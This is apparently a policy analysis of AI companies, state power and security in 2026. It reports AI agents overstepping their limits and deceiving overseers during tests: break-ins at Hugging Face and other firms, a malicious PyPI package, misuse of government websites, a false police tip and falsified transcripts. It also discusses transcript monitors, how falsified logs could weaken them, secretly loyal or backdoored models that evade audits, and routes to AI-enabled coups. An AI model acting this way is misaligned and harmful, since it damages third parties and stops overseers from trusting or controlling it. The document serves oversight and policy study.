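The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact the text, but the investigators report that it disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. They did not examine an earlier set of incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The account is therefore good evidence of what the agents under investigation did that week, but not of how often such things happen.

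Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI later tightened its controls, deactivated the research prototype involved and brought in outside reviewers. About a week after confirming the attack, OpenAI said its models had also targeted three other companies.

### Claude on other people's computers

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner had left the connection open by mistake, so the agents had not forced their way out of the test environment.

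Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. Anthropic is most worried about a case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen outside parties installed the package, and Mythos 5 used it to get into the systems of a real security company, according to SecurityWeek.

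Anthropic's report of 9 October covered milder behaviour but involved the state directly, because some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples:

- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
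- Mythos 5 took working access codes from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money.
- Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server through a flaw it had found there.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. Anthropic called the impact of all these cases minimal, and no public evidence contradicts that.

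### How the authorities found out

The companies told them after delays that depended mostly on how long the companies themselves took to notice. The earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed in July dated from April. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover incidents it had missed for three months.

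Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion. The false murder tip was submitted on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Philadelphia's police department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic discovered the October cases in late September, but the White House learned of them only on the day the company published them. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the administration then announced that AI companies must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Until then, officials had mainly been able to ask questions. After the Hugging Face attack, the House homeland security committee asked Sam Altman for an explanation, according to Assodigitale's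 *Casa Bianca, controlli riservati sui modelli di IA prima del rilascio*.

Existing laws don't cover these events well. American hacking law mainly covers people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and nobody at either company seems to have intended the break-ins. California's SB 53, as passed, requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developer in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI might belong in that category, but a break-in that hurts nobody probably doesn't. The government's pre-release review would not have helped much either, since the agents did all this during tests.

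### Whether catching such a system takes equally strong AI

In these cases, access to records mattered more than whether a defender's AI was as capable as the agents. The victims saw only some odd traffic on their own networks, and most missed it, whereas Anthropic could read each step its agents had taken.

Reading transcripts at this scale requires AI. Anthropic searched 481 million of them to find its four cases, and reading them at one minute each would take 4,000 people a year. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000 would produce about 4,800 false alarms, which a small team could check. The program doesn't have to be as capable as the agents it monitors, because recognising a break-in from the record is easier than carrying one out.

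That advantage would shrink if agents became good at falsifying the record. The small falsifications at OpenAI didn't prevent investigators from reconstructing the attack, but a more capable model might hide more. Keeping an independent log on hardware the agent can't reach would help more than having a more skilled reader examine the record.

Stopping an agent can be simpler still if it runs on the company's own machines. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software it built to block an agent's attempt to escape a test and alert a person. Anthropic also paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A government could order any of these measures without having its own frontier model.

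Having AI as capable as the company's would matter much more to a government if a model copied itself to computers outside the company's control. Nobody could then read the model's transcripts or switch off its servers, and defenders would have to find it by its effects, as they do with foreign hackers. The government would want the best available AI to help, and would probably have to borrow it from the company that had lost control of the model.

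### A duty to report incidents

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a mandatory reporting system a year before these events. Ortega, a researcher at the AI evaluator Apollo Research, modeled it on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, because accidents in those fields can also kill thousands.

Before a company releases a frontier model, it would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. One claim might be that the model can't help someone with technical skill but no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The company would have to support each claim with evidence. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, much as aviation authorities want to hear about near misses.

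The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, the agency could examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause. It could also require all relevant companies, including those that had no incident, to improve their safeguards.

That last power might have made a real difference in 2026. If an agency had learned of a faulty test environment in the spring, it could have told every company to check its own. The 24-hour rule would have helped less. It would have brought forward the news of the Philadelphia tip from 9 October to about 29 September, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. A company can't report an incident until it detects it, so a reporting rule would also need to set a standard for monitoring.

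The proposal also covers only models that companies have released to the public, so it would not have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use, and after 2026 that extension looks essential.

A broad definition of "incident" could overwhelm a small agency with reports, and a company that made vague claims would have less to report. METR has asked for something narrower. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log all such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of cases across all the major AI companies, so even the narrower version would require plenty of work.

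### Whether the government would guard the models better

The US government has also failed to keep dangerous software secure, which weakens the case for having the state hold the weights. In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that they had taken from the NSA. The following spring they released the Windows hacking tool that was later used in WannaCry. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack that started in Ukraine and spread around the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

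The CIA also failed to protect its hacking tools. In 2016 an employee, Joshua Schulte, stole a large collection of them, and the agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them the next year. An internal review estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times the size of the two-terabyte model described earlier, so the size of the weights is not much protection against an insider.

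These were agencies with vetted staff, closed networks and long experience of foreign spies. If they couldn't keep their most dangerous software secret, there is little reason to think they could guarantee that a model wouldn't be stolen. A stolen model might also do harm for longer than stolen software. Installing Microsoft's patch protected a computer from WannaCry, but no patch can disable a copy of a model on someone else's computer.

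Still, the comparison doesn't show that companies are safer. An agency uses its hacking tools on enemy networks, where an opponent may find them, but it could keep a model's weights on its own systems. And the NSA lost its tools despite strong security, whereas a determined state could probably defeat the companies' security.

Giving the government a copy of a model's weights would usually add to the risk of theft, because the company would still need its own copy to serve customers. If the company has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year and the agency has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of them does is about 7%. The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA hacking tools is therefore a good reason not to send the weights of every frontier model to the government, though it gives little reason to keep the NSA from helping companies protect the weights they already hold.

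Government custody would not prevent accidents with the models either. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

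## Using superior AI to coerce or take over the state

A company that guards its model well and keeps it under control could still use it against the government. There is no public evidence that any AI company has tried this. The concern rests on some history, a handful of experiments, and arguments about what superior AI would make possible.

### Influence, coercion and seizure of power

Every large company tries to influence the government, mostly by legal means. The lobbying that led Trump to cancel the signing of his AI order in May 2026 is an example. Better AI would help lobbyists find persuadable officials and draft arguments for each of them. AI companies also decide which positions their models will argue for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that this gives the companies power over political contests even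 if all sides can use the same models. Such persuasion is still ordinary influence as long as officials can say no without the company punishing the country.

A company coerces the state when it threatens to withhold its AI, or to use it, unless the state gives way on something else. For example, a company might threaten to switch off the tax agency's AI unless Congress drops a bill. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits wasn't coercion in this sense, because the company was setting terms for its own product.

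Facebook did something close to this in Australia in February 2021. Parliament was about to pass a bill making the company pay publishers for news, so Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its site. The pages of some health departments and emergency services disappeared too, which Facebook called a mistake. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored the news.

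What a company can gain by threatening to withdraw its AI depends on how much harm the withdrawal would do and whether officials believe the threat. Suppose that losing the AI would cost the state $20 billion before a replacement was ready. Officials put the chance that executives would carry out the threat at 10%, because the executives would lose customers and might go to prison. The expected harm is then $2 billion, so officials might grant a tax break worth $1 billion, but they wouldn't hand over control of the government. Officials would also have to weigh the risk that giving way invites another demand. A longer technical lead strengthens the threat because the state would have to wait longer for a replacement.

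Threatening to use AI against the government, for instance by publishing every unrepaired flaw in its computers, is extortion, and the police can arrest the people who do it. Pressure is harder to deal with when nobody makes a threat. Officials who know that one company's model runs the payments system may avoid annoying that company even if its executives never mention it.

A coerced government stays in place and can find another supplier before the next demand. In a seizure of power, a small group illegally takes control of the state's forces and decisions, and there may be no one left who can reverse it.

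### How AI could replace accomplices

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

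Their argument starts with the soldiers, police officers and clerks who can refuse an illegal order or warn others about it. If AI systems do their jobs and obey whoever is in charge, a leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation. A military made up of such systems would obey someone plotting a coup as readily as a lawful commander.

A company's leaders could gain control of military force through the systems that the state buys from them and deploys. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup, because someone at the company trained them to be secretly loyal to him.

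The plotters could also have abilities in hacking, weapons design and strategic planning that nobody else can match. If each copy of a model as good as a military planner needed eight H100 chips, a company with 1.2 million of them, the number Anthropic used at the end of 2025, could run 150,000 copies at once. By comparison, about 26,000 people work in the Pentagon building. All the copies would work for whoever gave them instructions, and the state might not know they existed.

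Each of these developments makes the others more dangerous. For example, superior hacking helps a plotter plant hidden loyalties, and those loyalties matter more once machines do the work of soldiers. But the argument is about AI that is broadly more capable than people and does much of a state's work. In December 2026, armies, police forces and courts still consist of people. AI has taken over far more of the work inside the AI companies than inside any army, so the part of the argument about sole access is closest to present conditions.

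### Hidden loyalties and how to find them

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. That actor, the "principal", could be a foreign state, a company or a single executive. A coding model with a narrow loyalty might insert one specific flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase. A model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the principal in every task and choose how to do so. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contrasts secret loyalties with open ones, which customers and the press can see and object to.

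In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. By that account, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which has to be deliberate. But it shows that a company can unknowingly release a model that favours its owner. Pentagon staff now use a later version of Grok.

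Researchers have since planted secret loyalties in models to test whether auditors can find them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only question the model detected nothing unless they knew whom the loyalty served, and little even then. Checks of the training data did reveal the loyalty, but an agency that buys a finished model usually can't see that data.

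In a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%. Most of that gain disappeared with the models that had learned their behaviour from examples and been trained hardest to hide it.

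The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more. But the test may also have been too easy, because the suspect models were far weaker than a frontier model, which might hide a secret better, and ten guesses is generous. For now, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought in *AI Integrity* that models then lacked the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf across many different tasks. The attack on Hugging Face makes this less reassuring, although OpenAI's agents schemed together in that attack for a test score rather than on anyone's behalf.

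Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects the danger to become serious once AI can do AI research by itself, because a secretly loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. But he thinks defenders have some advantages. A plotter would probably have to tell an AI researcher in plain language what to do, so a company can look for evidence of the plot in its staff's messages. The number of likely plotters is also small. About 25 people and offices would worry him most, and counting every insider with access to training raises the total to at most about 2,000. Auditors can work through a list of that size, which helps because they do better when they know whom to ask about.

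The government could also have models from different companies check each other's work, because one plotter is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This would work badly if one company were far ahead, because a weaker model might miss a subtle flaw in a better model's code. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the others.

### A company with a year's lead

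Suppose a company has a model a year ahead of anything an agency can use, and its leaders decide to take over the country. The table lists what they would need besides the model.

| Need | What the AI could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Plans, hacking, designs for drones | Factories, ammunition, large numbers of soldiers or robots |
| Territory | Almost nothing | Ground that the police and army can't reach |
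| Legitimacy | Persuasive messages, forged evidence | Officials, judges and banks that accept the new orders |
| Electricity | More efficient use of power | Power stations and fuel |
| Chips | Better designs, more work from each chip | New chips, which come mostly from factories in Taiwan |
| Staff who obey | Replacements for many programmers and analysts | Guards, electricians, repair crews |

The AI could do a great deal of thinking for the company but provide very little of what it needs physically. A shortage of new chips would take years to matter, since the company could keep running the ones it has. But a data centre stops soon after it loses power, and even one with its own generators needs fuel from outside. The company's leaders therefore couldn't risk an open fight until they had armed forces on their side.

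A company could try to build its own armed forces. Davidson and colleagues consider a company that uses AI to run robot factories and arms itself, but that would take a long time and be hard to hide from satellites, suppliers and tax inspectors. Taking over existing forces would be quicker, whether by hacking them, building loyalty to the company into their AI systems or winning over their commanders. A company seeking power would therefore depend mostly on gaining control of the state's own weapons, computers and officials. A one-year lead in AI would help with all of these methods but wouldn't guarantee that any of them succeeded.

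### How far persuasion could go

Researchers have measured one of these abilities, persuasion, fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which AI models and people tried to change the minds of almost 7,000 participants through typed conversations. The models moved participants' views on policy 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. The models' advantage over professional canvassers was 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

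In a follow-up a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

The models won mainly by writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. A model limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which is worrying for elections. But an advantage in writing speed would probably shrink in a private meeting with a general.

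Other experiments find that AI is persuasive when people agree to talk to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions.

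Someone planning a coup would prefer to persuade people without their noticing, but the evidence that AI can do this is much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 3,160 participants were given a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation, which voters can refuse to have, moved it by 21 points.

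Changing the votes of even 1% of a chatbot's users could decide a close election. If 40% of 150 million voters used one company's chatbot and covert arguments changed the votes of 1% of those users, 600,000 people would vote differently. Fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 American presidential election. Votes are probably harder to shift than opinions on one economic policy, so this is likely an overestimate. A shift of that size would also be far too small to make a country accept rule by a company.

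There is also little sign of such effects outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) agrees that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

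None of these studies tested whether AI can get an officer to break his oath. A plotter needs only a few such people and could also bribe or blackmail them, and superior AI might help by finding their debts and secrets. The experiments give good reason to doubt that AI could persuade a whole population to accept a coup, but they are much weaker evidence that it couldn't persuade a dozen people in key jobs.

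### The East India Company

The best-known firm with its own army is the East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade in Asia. In 1757, at Plassey in Bengal, about 3,000 of its soldiers defeated an army of perhaps 50,000. The company won largely because it had made a secret deal with one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back and became ruler of Bengal as a reward. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. By the early 19th century, it had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

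The East India Company took over the state in Bengal with help from an insider. It never threatened the British government in the same way. Its army was months away by sea, its directors and their money were in Britain, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter. It relied instead on its considerable influence in British politics. In 1783 it campaigned against a bill that would have put outside commissioners in charge of it. The House of Lords rejected the bill after King George III made his opposition known, and the king then dismissed the government that had proposed it.

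Parliament got control back in stages, beginning when the company ran out of money. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and in return created a governor-general for Bengal and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about India's government. An act of 1784 set up a board in London to supervise the company's political decisions. Parliament ended most of the company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After the company's Indian soldiers began a huge rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army. Some of the company's European soldiers protested at the transfer, and thousands went home.

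This took 85 years, and for much of that time Parliament knew what was happening. At the pace AI is advancing in 2026, a government could not safely wait for a company's finances to fail, and it has less leverage over a firm that investors value at almost $2 trillion than over one that needs a loan. But the US government has an advantage that Parliament lacked, because American companies keep many of their most important assets in data centres that American police can physically reach.

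### Force, rivals and staff

The most obvious reason to doubt that a company could carry out a coup is that the state has the soldiers, police and courts. To defeat a nuclear-armed state from outside, an attacker would need what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", an advantage so large that it cancels out even nuclear weapons. The state could stop a company inside its borders more simply, by obtaining a warrant and cutting off the company's power.

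Supporters of the argument reply that force works only if officials see the danger and their own systems obey them. A careful company wouldn't break the law until it was ready, and the government's AI could have hidden loyalties that make it misread the warning signs or fail at the critical moment. This is a good reply for a state that relies on AI for its defence, but it doesn't yet apply to the United States, where officers can still act on orders given by phone.

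Competition between AI companies is, for now, among the better protections against a takeover. A competitor two months behind can soon offer the government a model nearly as good, and it has a strong reason to expose a plot. In 2026 the three leading American companies were releasing models of similar strength within weeks of each other. Competitors might fall further behind once AI does most of the research, though faster research alone doesn't lengthen a lead. One person might also plant secret loyalties in several companies' models, which would weaken this protection.

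A company's own staff could refuse to help it coerce or take over the state. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that staff can overrule the people formally in charge, though in this case they used that power to support a chief executive.

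The protection also weakens as AI replaces employees. Suppose everyone who knows of a plot has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 200 people have to know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance falls to about 10%. The companies are already moving toward replacing employees with AI for ordinary business reasons, so the number of people who could secretly alter a model is worth tracking even if nobody has bad intentions.

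### When the head of government has the AI

A president or prime minister is at least as likely as a company's leaders to seize power by these means, and already commands the armed forces, controls the territory and has the legal authority that a company's leaders would have to invent. Of the needs in the table, a president or prime minister mainly lacks staff who will obey an illegal order, and AI could take their place.

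On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough legislators got into the building to vote unanimously against martial law, and Yoon gave way before morning. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, a restraint that would have been missing if Yoon had sent armed drones that obeyed only him.

History also gives more reason to worry about leaders than about companies. Elected presidents have overthrown their own constitutions many times, as Alberto Fujimori did when he closed Peru's Congress in 1992 with the army's support. It is hard to name a company that has overthrown the government of its own country. Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won the race for advanced AI might not stay internally stable.

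A supplier's power to refuse, which was at issue in some of the disputes of 2026, can hamper a lawful government but can also check an unlawful one. The June memorandum's rule that no company may disable an AI system removes part of that check, and a government monopoly on AI would remove more of it. The most dangerous combination may be a head of government working with a company's leaders, since together they would have nearly everything in the table.

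One commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily have other people control it at the same time. If the AI had its own goals, the plotters would have made it very easy for the AI to take power instead.

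## China, and allied states without a leading AI company

The American government can give orders to the AI companies it depends on or take them to court. Most of its allies have no frontier AI company, so they depend both on a private firm that owns the best AI and on a foreign government that can decide who gets it. China has several strong AI companies, and outsiders often assume its ruling party can take whatever those companies make.

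### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, had fewer. A researcher at Amazon then reported a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the report to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

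On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality.

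Anthropic and the US government disagree about how serious the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details and that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, which rival models could also do. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the officials never raised this.

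British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers who had built Fable into their work lost access without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that it had "zero chance" of getting one. The European Union secured an offer of Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The US ban didn't cover the older Mythos Preview, which about 200 institutions in 15 countries could use, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

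G7 leaders met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron said France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because in both cases many institutions had relied on the same thing.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted American partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1,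 the FT reports*. European defenders therefore waited about three months instead of 19 days.

### What the shutdown showed

Anthropic thought the order was wrong and the evidence weak, but it complied almost at once. It had legal grounds to resist, because export law covers transfers of goods, software and technical data, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner receives an export by typing a question to a model in an American data centre. Its compliance counts against the idea that a frontier company can defy its own government. It is weaker evidence about a company that hides a model, since officials could act only because they knew about this one.

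The order also hurt the United States. Parts of the NSA lost access to the newest Mythos, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that a company can't easily develop its next model if its foreign researchers aren't allowed to work with the current one. A government would need a more precise restriction to keep a model from foreigners for long. The US government may have found one by August, when CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House calls this arrangement voluntary.

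AI Frontiers considers the short-term harm to Europe small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Fable and stayed on sale, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration. Both conditions could change, and the same letter would do much more damage if one American company were far ahead and European tax offices and armies ran on its model.

### Access for Britain, a national supplier for France

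Britain mostly tries to secure access to other countries' AI. In a July 2025 Economist article, a British source said that everyone in the country's intelligence agencies could use a language model for top-secret work. The source didn't name the models, but they are probably American, because Britain has no major AI developer. The US government couldn't switch off a copy on a closed British network, but it could block Britain from getting the next version.

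AI companies have a reason to share their models early with Britain's AI Security Institute, because it can test them well and is much better funded than its American counterpart. But the tests depend on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, explaining that only American organisations had it. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

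Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that, according to an American official, the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. This is sensible for Washington, but British agencies use much of the same software. If a new model can find flaws in that software, British systems may stay exposed while the Americans repair theirs.

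The White House relented in October after British lobbying. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The restriction therefore seems to have lasted only weeks. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute still thinks Britain can't base a strategy on this access for more than two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

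Britain also has a £500 million fund for home-grown AI developers. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power, so the whole fund would cover about two weeks of that bill. It could support useful specialised companies, but it won't pay for a British frontier model.

France puts more weight on owning its tools. Its defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, has a partnership with Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's only large developer of AI models. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement giving all the armed forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Mistral's Saba model is especially good at Arabic and regional languages such as Tamil, and an intelligence service may value that more than a high general score.

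Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that four days after the American order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a Mistral-based tool for the civil service. He also said that a French firm would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir responded that it had renewed its contract there for several years in late 2025 and that the contract was still in force, which suggests that even a determined government can't replace a supplier quickly.

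France's approach protects it from a foreign order to stop using a model, but leaves it with a weaker one. In June, investors were discussing valuing Mistral at about €20 billion, roughly 1% of what Anthropic was worth in November. A company's value indicates how much it can spend on chips and researchers, though not how capable its models are. Mistral also trains on Nvidia's chips, so the US government could still slow it down by restricting them.

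Allies can apply some pressure in return, because American companies can't do without the machines and factories for making advanced chips in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Withholding them would take months to have an effect and would lose the allies a lot of business, so the threat is more useful for deterring a long ban than for ending a short one.

A government can also download an open Chinese model, which nobody can take back. The New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer warns that American threats to cut off access could push Europeans toward these models. They would then have to worry about hidden loyalties in the models, which auditors are still bad at finding.

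### Whether Beijing has whatever its companies have

China's policy of civil-military fusion aims to make civilian research and industry serve the armed forces. Generous and colleagues write that America has trouble using frontier models for defence, while Chinese AI companies are tightly integrated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They cite only one source for the claim about China, and their paper argues for more American spending, so the claim needs testing.

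The Chinese state can demand help from companies. A 2017 law obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work, and no Chinese company could fight such a demand in public as Anthropic fought the Pentagon. The Communist Party has committees inside large private firms. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to name one of three directors. In 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant days before trading was to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. A Chinese AI company that refused to help the army would risk much more than Anthropic did.

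Even a government with the power to demand a model may not have it in use. The PLA buys much of its AI through tenders, as other armies do. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University, examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. State arms makers and research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. This is good evidence that civilian technology reaches the army, but through ordinary buying, with the delays that involves.

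In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters later found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders show what the PLA wants to buy, not whether it works. They are also weak evidence that DeepSeek itself is helping the military, because the company publishes its weights and a contractor can install the model without its help.

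Under Beijing's rules, as under Washington's, officials don't automatically learn about companies' internal models. Since 2023, companies have had to submit chatbots for a security assessment and register them before offering them to the Chinese public, but the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of some models abroad but exempts technology that is already public. Such controls could keep a strong model inside China, but they would not put it on the army's computers.

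### Whether Chinese agencies lag too

Chinese agencies probably lag behind Chinese companies, but perhaps by less than American agencies lag behind American companies. The best Chinese models are often open, so an agency can start installing one on the day of its release. The agency still has to connect the model to secret networks, test it and train people to use it. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Sam Bresnick, 2024) found many doubts among Chinese defence experts about their army's data, networks and testing.

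Chips are a further limit. DW reports that Clemens Fuest, head of the German research institute ifo, puts China's share of the world's AI infrastructure at 15% and America's at 75%. American experts think China is probably years behind in making advanced chips. The state can order a data centre to serve the army first, but those chips then can't be used to train the next model. State pressure can also slow a company down. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures.

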